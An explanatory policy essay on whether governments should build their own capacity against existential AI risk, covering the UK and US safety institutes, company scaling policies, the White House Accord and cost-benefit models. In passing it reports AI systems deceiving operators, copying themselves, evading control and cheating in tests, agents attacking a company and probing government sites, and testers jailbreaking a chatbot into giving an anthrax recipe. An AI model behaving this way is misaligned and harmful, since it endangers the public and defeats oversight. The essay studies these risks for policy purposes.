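# Whether governments should build their own capacity to address existential risk from AI

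## What does it mean for a government to have its own capacity to address existential risk from AI?

Government capacity means the staff, knowledge, equipment, access and legal powers that let a government act on a problem itself. Private companies build almost all frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the people who run them say the technology could endanger humanity, and since 2023 several governments have set up expert bodies to examine that danger for themselves.

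### How advanced AI might cause a catastrophe

Misuse is the easiest route to picture. A model that can explain biology or write software can also help somebody make a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but the refusals do not always work. In May 2026 The New York Times described four British government testers who sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The fear is that a model with weak refusals could give attackers expert knowledge they could never have acquired alone.

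Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Training shapes a model's behaviour only indirectly, so a system may end up with aims slightly different from those its makers intended. This matters much more once the system can work around people's efforts to notice and fix the fault. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists abilities to watch for in AI systems: deceiving human operators, copying themselves without help, adapting to human attempts to intervene, and helping to create more powerful AI systems. If AI systems came to build their own successors with little or no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement, people could have far less time to notice a fault.

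The third route is a concentration of power, which requires neither terrorists nor a malfunction. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A small group whose AI systems did that work reliably would no longer need those people, and might hold power that nobody could take back.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very many deaths or a national disaster, from which humanity could still recover. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors would rebuild and presumably rewrite their laws. Losing control of AI could be existential because there might be nobody left who was able to reverse it. A permanent dictatorship could also be existential, even if hardly anyone died in setting it up.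 The distinction matters for policy because governments have learned much of what they know about safety from accidents, and they cannot learn from an accident that humanity does not survive.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. British ministers were cautious when they founded their institute. The foreword to the founding document calls the existence of some of the risks "contentious and polarising", and the UK government's press release of the same day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, lists the complete loss of control over AI among the most unlikely but extreme dangers.

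### Five levels of capacity

What a government can do about these dangers falls roughly into five levels, which run from watching to building.

1. Following developments. Officials track what AI systems can do, who is building them and with what resources. In Britain a unit called the Central AI Risk Function, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is an example. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that this level needs legal force behind it: developers should have to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and employees who blow the whistle should have protection. Otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew that it existed. The paper also concedes that existing benchmarks often miss the capabilities that matter, so a report from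 a developer may not be worth much to a reader without the expertise to question it.

2. Testing models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The US Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so the American testers needed nobody's permission. For most leading American models they do need it, especially for pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before the public can use it.

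3. Researching safeguards. These are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions. Britain's AI Security Institute studies how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and how people could keep control of a system that does not. It does part of this research in-house and has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

4. Enforcing rules and responding to emergencies. The clearest example comes from another industry. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), points to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose staff crash cars into walls, publish the data and then set national safety standards. The equivalent for AI would be an authority that could delay a release, fine a developer or order it to switch a model off.

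5. Building AI. A government can pay for its own models, or for the computers and engineers that such models require. Britain moved some way towards this in April 2023, when ministers promised £100 million for a taskforce that was to give the country "sovereign" capabilities in AI.

A government can have one of these levels of capacity without the others. Britain has the first three and very little of the fourth. The founding document of its AI institute says that the institute is not a regulator, will not declare any system "safe" and bears no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Conversely, a parliament could pass a law with heavy fines for unsafe models and employ nobody able to tell whether a developer's safety report was true. Ministers could also finance a national model while knowing little about the foreign models that most of their citizens use.

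At every level, a government must separately choose who does the work. If it accepts a public duty to ensure that dangerous models are tested, it may use its own staff, as the American car-safety agency does. It may pay contractors or universities, as the British institute does with its grants. Or it may require firms to do the work and report the results, which is roughly what *The Closing Window* recommends for tracking capabilities. British ministers argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because the testers need access to very sensitive knowledge. This is persuasive for some tests, because judging whether a chatbot's instructions for a nerve agent would work requires knowing the correct ones. But testing whether a model deceives its operators requires no state secrets, and governments already give security clearance to private contractors.

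### From a proposal to two institutes

The idea that officials should do some of this themselves is older than the institutes. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to regularly measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic. They compared the scheme to inflation figures and traffic counts, which governments collect routinely. Officials would test commercial systems on existing datasets and analyse research papers to see which fields were advancing. They would also track where large amounts of computing power were being used, since more computing power tends to make language models and some other systems more capable. There was a precedent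 in 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups.

Whittlestone and Clark expected that if governments measured AI themselves instead of buying the measurements in, the results would fit the decisions policymakers actually faced, because the people measuring and the people deciding would work closely together. They also expected in-house work to produce civil servants who understood the technology and could advise other departments, which a contract would not do. Outsiders could still do much of the labour, provided that officials set the objectives and kept the core datasets and search tools. Whittlestone and Clark also recognised that the plan might fail if a government created a measurement body with no connection to policymakers.

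If governments did nothing, they predicted, companies would deploy harmful systems that officials had no tools to deal with. The gap in knowledge would widen until some release surprised policymakers and led to hurried, ill-informed law. Industry would also fund measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests. These forecasts are hard to score because they assumed inaction, and several governments did act, though only partly.

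The proposal is a limited precedent for work on existential risk. Most of its worked examples concern biased software, mainly facial recognition, although the authors also mention early warning of strategically important capabilities. They expressly declined to ask for privileged access to companies, so officials would see only what an ordinary customer sees, and only after a model's release. The institutes of 2023 started from the premise that access after release is too late.

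Britain's institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers announced on 24 April 2023 and modelled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. It was named after the large, general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, its funding was to go towards infrastructure for such models and buying AI for public services. Safety was one of several aims, alongside economic growth and national competitiveness. On 7 September, as a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament records, it became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

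The New York Times traces the institute's origin to a meeting in Downing Street that year, at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalled that the pace had surprised even them. He announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to the technology secretary's letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), and launched it on 2 November at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce's researchers moved into the institute, while the department kept the taskforce's other jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Ministers had thus separated testing and safeguards research from building in a little over six months.

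Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced the American institute the same week, at Bletchley Park on 1 November (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*). Her department placed it inside NIST, the agency that had tested the face recognition systems, and tasked it with developing standards for testing AI models and providing environments in which researchers could evaluate emerging risks (US Department of Commerce, 2023, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*).

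Both bodies have since changed their names, and some of the changes altered their purpose. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, by then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement's examples do not include loss of control. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and he seems to have been right about loss of control, since AISI still lists research on whether AI systems could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

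The American institute's remit changed further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reported his complaint that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) described NASA's rush to comply. By 12 October news reports were calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

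According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These are mostly catastrophic rather than existential risks. The page doesn't rule out work on loss of control, and the centre's staff have written about AI agents that cheat in tests, but a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated fits awkwardly into this remit. The centre's job also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an odd task to combine with safety testing.

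Much of this is disputed. Sunak told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should do the marking. Others would leave it to the developers, who know their models best, or to private auditors. People who want the state involved disagree about how far up the five levels it should go, because a licensing regime or a national model costs more than a team of analysts and is harder to disband. Whether one country can lead is also disputed. In 2023, British ministers wanted their country to become the home of AI safety, but they accepted that the risks were global, and the institute they founded relies on mostly American companies agreeing to share their models for testing.

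## Why not leave the risk to the companies that build AI?

Companies already have good reasons to make their models safe. If a chatbot deletes a customer's files, its maker loses that customer and may be sued. The economic case for government involvement is that these reasons do not grow in proportion to the harm, so a company that takes reasonable care to prevent deleted files may still take far too little care to prevent an epidemic.

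### Why a company would spend too little on safety

Most of the people whom a catastrophe would hurt are neither customers nor shareholders of the company that caused it. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders and so never appears in the company's accounts. The usual remedy is legal liability, which gives a company a reason to prevent damage by making it pay for the damage it does. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so once it is bankrupt, further damage costs its shareholders nothing. Liability also could not be enforced after human extinction, because there would be no courts.

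A hypothetical example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, roughly the value at which Anthropic was preparing to go public, according to Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026). Suppose also that one of its models could cause $20 trillion of damage, and that the company could spend $5 billion on a safeguard that lowers the chance of this from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

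- Value to society: 0.001 × $20 trillion = $20 billion.
- Value to shareholders: at most 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

After the cost of the safeguard, society as a whole would be $15 billion better off, but the shareholders would be at least $4 billion worse off. The shareholders would break even only if the safeguard cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, while society would break even at 0.025. A company run purely for profit would refuse any safeguard that fell between those two figures, even though the public should want it. If the possible damage were $200 trillion, the safeguard would be worth ten times as much to society but no more to shareholders.

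Safety is also a shared good. When a company finds a way to stop a model from explaining how to make nerve agents and publishes the method, its rivals can copy it for free. Everyone benefits from the lower risk, but the company can't charge them for it.

Managers who counted the whole $20 trillion as their own company's loss would in principle buy the safeguard, but good intentions do not solve the problem of competition. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that, whenever the safeguard prevents this company's disaster, a less careful rival causes the same disaster anyway. The safeguard then lowers the overall risk by only 0.02 percentage points. That is worth $4 billion to the world, less than the safeguard's $5 billion cost, so even a perfectly public-spirited company would be right to refuse it. If the safeguard also delayed the company's model by six months, the rival would probably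 take some of its customers. A rule that made both companies adopt the safeguard would cost $10 billion and restore up to $20 billion of benefit.

The example leaves out a lot that influences real companies. Their owners want to stay alive, which doesn't appear on a balance sheet. This should make executives more careful about extinction than financial losses alone would, although an executive who expects a rival to build the dangerous system anyway will not feel much safer by holding back. The wish to survive also does little to prevent disasters that executives would expect to live through, or a concentration of power that might benefit them. Large investors such as pension funds also own shares in many other companies, so a catastrophe would cost them far more than their stake in one developer.

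Reputation and customers' demands also matter. If the safeguard also made the model more reliable, and banks paid $4 billion extra for that, the shareholders would no longer lose money on it. But customers can reward only what they can observe. A bank will soon notice if a model ignores instructions, but it cannot notice that the chance of an unprecedented disaster has fallen from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

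### What the companies have done without being made to

The companies' record is better than you would expect if they cared only about profit. They also know their systems best, because their engineers can inspect a model's training and its behaviour in daily use, while an outside tester usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. They probably fund most technical safety research too, since much of it needs their models and computers.

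Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023, is a good example. The company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic reported that the policy had pushed it to develop filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and that it had activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such documents. This is a company's assessment of itself, but the rival frameworks and the laws do exist. Copying discourages a company that cares only about profit from spending on safety, but these results suggest that it can be the goal for a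 company that wants the industry to change.

In April 2026 Anthropic chose to hold back a model called Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities. It instead let firms including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft use the model to find and repair flaws in important software (Ball, *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*). Some observers doubted that the model was so dangerous, but the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve took the claim seriously enough to call an urgent meeting of bank leaders. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that releasing an equally capable model without warning would probably have been legal.

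Both leading American developers then paused some of their work that summer. OpenAI, whose agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, stopped part of its training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August, according to its September post Path to Astra. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside testing of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites, and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

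These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes slow down without being legally required to, even when they lose time in a very competitive market. However, OpenAI paused after its agents had already done something alarming, and that is a poor model for dangers where the first accident might leave no chance to recover. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

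Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed that unconditional promise.

Anthropic cited competition as its reason for easing its safety restrictions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe as a result. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid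 slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* there was no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrower cases. It will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short. The policy requires no delay in what is probably the most likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit,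 and it did so that summer.

Another reason for the change, besides competition, was that Anthropic had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. In the worked example, a company in a similar position would have to spend $5 billion without knowing whether the safeguard cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points or not at all.

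The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing safety promises from any developer. That probably goes too far, given what Anthropic did in the following months. But a promise to pause is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic has now explained that it can't make one under those conditions. Anthropic also wrote that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations would likely be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which of their safety arguments were adequate.

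### The White House Accord

The US government chose a gentler approach. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) reproduces its four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor should check it again. A committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the faults are fixed.

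The Accord creates no legal duty; Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method of testing. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies for the US government compared the Accord with those agreements, which by law had to be verifiable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers, and they use "will" only when they undertake to meet regularly. The former official's deeper objection was that the Accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

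Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the commitment as in many ways a positive step and saw a path to a standard for self-regulation. He thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

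The Accord has since become a little firmer. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date.

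An agreement of this kind could ease the race, because each company would know that its rivals were bearing the same costs. That works only if companies can tell when a rival is cheating and cheating is penalized. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, and there is no set penalty for cheating. Townhall argues that the market provides a penalty, since a company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits, lost customers and angry investors. These pressures are real, but they stop growing once a company stands to lose everything it is worth.

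### The case for letting the market lead

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", under which people may build and sell a new technology without first asking the state. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he contrasts this approach with the precautionary principle, which in its strict form forbids a risky activity until somebody proves it safe. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* states his rule that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

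In the R Street Institute interview *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, Thierer blamed excessive precaution for regulation that wiped out the nuclear power industry, and he worried that governments would do the same to AI before people saw its benefits. The harm from such a mistake is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people a missing technology would have saved.

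*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) recommended continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies, which would also build ethical norms. Thierer firmly rejected world government. In Technology Liberation Front's *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk?* (2023), he recalled that the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that human life would end within the century unless a single government held all the major weapons. Russell was wrong, and Thierer added that such a government would have created existential risks of its own. This concern is serious because a world government with no rivals could become the permanent dictatorship that people fear from AI.

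Winter and Bullock accept much of this. They agree that overregulation of nuclear power did great harm, and think it probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. But they observe that hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI acquires military uses on a similar scale, governments will regulate it whatever libertarians prefer. Winter and Bullock therefore suspect that confidence in the market usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will ever become that powerful.

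They then argue that the fear of bad regulation is a reason to build government capacity. Like Whittlestone and Clark, they expect a surprised government to pass hasty laws, which might burden companies without protecting the public. It takes years to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and design lawful powers, so a government that waits for proof will start too late. They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well, an approach they call radical optionality. They think the burden on companies can be tiny. By their account, a reporting rule that the US government proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

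The comparison with weapons shows that some oversight is coming, but not how much would be wise. A bomb has no civilian customers, whereas Ball considers Mythos both a weapon and a potential consumer product, and a state that kept such models from the public would lose the product. Officials given new powers will also probably use them. Pethokoukis, in *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, cites Thierer's complaint that an informal national security review in Washington can delay a model's release with little public explanation. A rich developer can withstand the delay, but Pethokoukis thinks a startup that publishes its models openly cannot.

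Still, Thierer's own rule requires a capable government. It makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats, so someone has to notice when a model becomes one. The developer may know first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it also has the most to lose by announcing the threat. A government that followed Thierer strictly would still want people who could track and test models, and it could let everything else proceed.

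### What a government can add

A company can set limits only on its own work. It may not be free to agree on a slowdown with its rivals, because competition law exists largely to stop leading sellers from jointly restricting what they sell. Anthropic's chief executive has asked Washington for narrow exemptions from that law so that the top developers could coordinate. Townhall sees this as an attempt to freeze competition and protect the two market leaders. That suspicion is reasonable even if the executives are sincere. A government could impose the same limits on every developer and judge whether a proposed limit was about safety or market share, provided that it employed people who understood the technology. Private auditors and others could do some of that checking, but only a government can make the resulting limits compulsory.

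So far the American government has held back from using this authority. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order in June let federal officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agreed. National authority also stops at the border, so no American rule would bind Z.ai in China. Governments compete with one another too, and a president who fears losing to a foreign rival may reason as a company does. The argument about outsiders applies to governments as well, since a country that takes risks with AI also imposes them on foreigners, who have no vote there.

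Governments and AI companies may each be counting on the other to manage the risk. Campaigners against the development of superintelligence wrote in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) that policymakers they met in Washington assumed the companies had their systems under control, and that people in the industry told the campaigners regulation would fix the problem.

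Governments also hold secrets that companies lack. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile state is trying to steal a model, or that a terrorist group is looking for help with a pathogen. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that securing models against theft by the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. This supports close contact between intelligence agencies and companies more than it supports a large government laboratory, although somebody in government must know enough about AI to recognise which secrets matter.

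The last difference is who has the right to decide. Choosing between a 0.3 per cent and a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster means choosing how much danger other people should live with. A company's board answers to its shareholders, whereas legislators can question a minister and voters can remove one. This accountability depends on the public knowing what the government is doing. In September 2026 ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework under which his officials were reviewing frontier models. A Pew poll that Townhall cites found that 67 per cent of Americans did not trust the government to regulate AI, slightly more than the 60 per cent who did not trust the companies. Reviewing models under unpublished rules is unlikely to earn officials more trust.

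## Is it worth one country's money, and should it pay before the danger is certain?

A country that pays to lower a global risk bears the whole cost but receives a small part of the benefit. The spending can still be worthwhile if the country values its own people's safety highly enough, and British officials already have a figure for that value.

### What £66 million a year would have to achieve

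The number comes from HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for judging spending proposals. Officials use it to put a price on small changes in the risk of death, rather than on a life itself. This price is known as the value of a prevented fatality. If a safer road junction lowers the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million people, and each would pay £2 for that, the junction prevents one death on average and is worth £2 million. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives about £2.4 million for each road death in Great Britain, and the Treasury raises its own figure every year, according to an answer published by Parallel Parliament. Rounding down to £2 million makes the following test slightly harder to pass.

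Britain has about 69 million people, and its AI Security Institute costs about £66 million a year.

- Value of all British lives on this measure: 69 million × £2 million = £138 trillion.
- Cut in extinction risk that would justify a year's budget: £66 million ÷ £138 trillion = about 1 in 2 million.

In other words, each person pays 96 pence to lower their chance of dying that year by 1 in 2 million. The institute would also break even if it prevented an average of 33 deaths a year without reducing the risk of extinction at all. It could do that by taking about 1 in 21,000 off the chance of an epidemic that killed 1 per cent of Britons.

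The world has about 120 times as many people as Britain. If every life counts for £2 million, a safety gain worth £66 million to Britain is worth about £8 billion to the world, and spending £66 million would be worthwhile for the world even if it cut the risk by only 1 in 250 million. Britain acting for itself would refuse any project whose effect fell between that threshold and its own. Every other country has the same reason to let others pay, since it would be protected either way. This free-riding probably means that governments together spend too little. An investment that passes Britain's own test is still worth making, though, even if other countries gain more from it. Duplication is a better reason to hesitate. If American testers would have found the same fault a week later, British spending only gets it found a week sooner.

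Nobody can tell whether a particular institute passes the test, though. Road engineers can count deaths before and after they rebuild a junction, but there is no such record for human extinction, and a change of 1 in 2 million would be too small to detect even if there were. An institute might also raise the risk by that much, if ministers became complacent because their own experts were testing models, and nobody would notice that either. So the calculation doesn't prove that the institute is worth its budget. It does make the price a weak objection, and the main question is then whether this kind of work helps at all.

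HM Treasury has the same difficulty with defence. It accepts that peace and security cannot easily be measured in money, so officials typically judge defence proposals by cost-effectiveness, or how cheaply each would achieve a given aim. That method seems better for AI risk too. Ministers would decide which dangers they wanted to understand and control, and officials would then compare ways of doing so.

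### Jones's estimate for a whole society

£66 million is about 0.002 per cent of Britain's annual output. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones's (2025) estimates of what a society should spend on the problem in total are thousands of times larger.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, uses Covid-19 to show that a society will pay heavily to avoid a small risk of death. The disease had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 per cent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output as they limited economic activity to avoid it. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. American officials value a prevented death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average output per person of about $85,000 a year.

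His model has one decision-maker, who stands for everybody and divides income between consumption and safety. A single danger of extinction arrives at the end of a period. Part of the risk is beyond anyone's control, and the rest shrinks as spending grows:

remaining risk = fixed part + removable part × e^(−effectiveness × spending)

Each extra dollar therefore removes less risk than the one before, and the decision-maker stops spending when the next dollar would bring more satisfaction if it were consumed instead. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent, it arrives after ten years, and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. This case gives no weight to people who are not yet born. The table gives the best level of spending for this case and for cases that change one assumption.

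| Case | Best spending each year, % of GDP | Risk left, % |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

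The baseline result, however, is inconsistent with the figures behind it. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output, or roughly $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The spending would therefore cost about four times what it is worth. The equations in this draft, dated March 2025, appear to include ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year in the cost. If the cost also included all ten years, each ten-year result would apply to a risk ten times as high. The 8.3 per cent of GDP in the table's second row would be right for a risk of 5 per cent, and at a risk of 1 per cent the best amount to spend would be zero.

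This weakens the paper's claim to have shown that even a small risk justifies enormous spending, but it doesn't refute the idea. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Anyone who believes those figures and Jones's guesses about effectiveness should still want to spend several per cent of GDP.

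A second model puts less weight on what the money can achieve. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) found that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI. This held even when the risk was about 1 per cent, the estimate the paper attributes to Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who doubts the danger. But the result assumes that the sacrifice brings both complete safety and extremely fast growth, and whether any policy could achieve that is a separate question.

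Neither result transfers directly to Britain. The models assume a single decision-maker, with nobody to free-ride on, whereas a real country would pay for its own spending and share the benefit with 8 billion others. The money in these models could equally go to company laboratories, universities or a government institute. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

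### Paying before the danger is certain

Winter and Bullock derive radical optionality, their advice to prepare now and regulate heavily only if necessary, from four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will bring, or how best to manage them.
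3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

They do not try to prove the first premise. The second is why they avoid detailed rules, since lawmakers who write such rules early tend to regulate the wrong thing. The personal computer made a 1992 US law on home taping mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built one of the world's best models from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators find such mistakes hard to reverse, whereas a minister can move a team of experts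 to another problem in a week.

"Radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on being prepared. They argue that even with a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money, a 5 per cent chance of some positive impact on such an important transition would justify the cost a thousand times over.

The spending would not be worthwhile unless it reduced the risk by enough. Suppose Britain spent £10 billion on a scheme with a 5 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion. On the figures above, the expected benefit to Britain would be £6,900. Winter and Bullock's actual proposals, such as reporting rules, better hiring and more testing, are easier to defend because they are cheap enough to justify without arguing for an unlimited budget.

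A smaller example supports the argument about timing better than the original one does. Suppose Britain spends £500 million on preparation, enough to run its institute for about seven and a half years. Suppose also that in an AI emergency, a competent response would save the country £50 billion compared with a clumsy one. That saving is less than 2 per cent of Britain's annual output, which is not extravagant compared with the losses from Covid-19. The preparation breaks even if there is a 1 per cent chance that it brings about the saving, since 0.01 × £50 billion = £500 million.

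That 1 per cent has to be the chance that three things are all true: the emergency happens, the preparation is what makes the response competent, and the warning comes too late for the government to prepare afterwards. For example, chances of 10 per cent, 50 per cent and 20 per cent respectively multiply to 1 per cent. The third condition matters because, if the warning comes five years ahead and an institute takes three years to build, a government can wait without losing anything and may never have to spend the £500 million. The argument therefore depends mostly on Winter and Bullock's fourth premise.

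The required chance is higher if the benefit comes later. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets a rate of 3.5 per cent a year, after inflation, to convert future benefits into today's money. If the £50 billion arrives in ten years, it is worth about £35 billion now, and the required chance rises to 1.4 per cent.

### Four reasons to hold back

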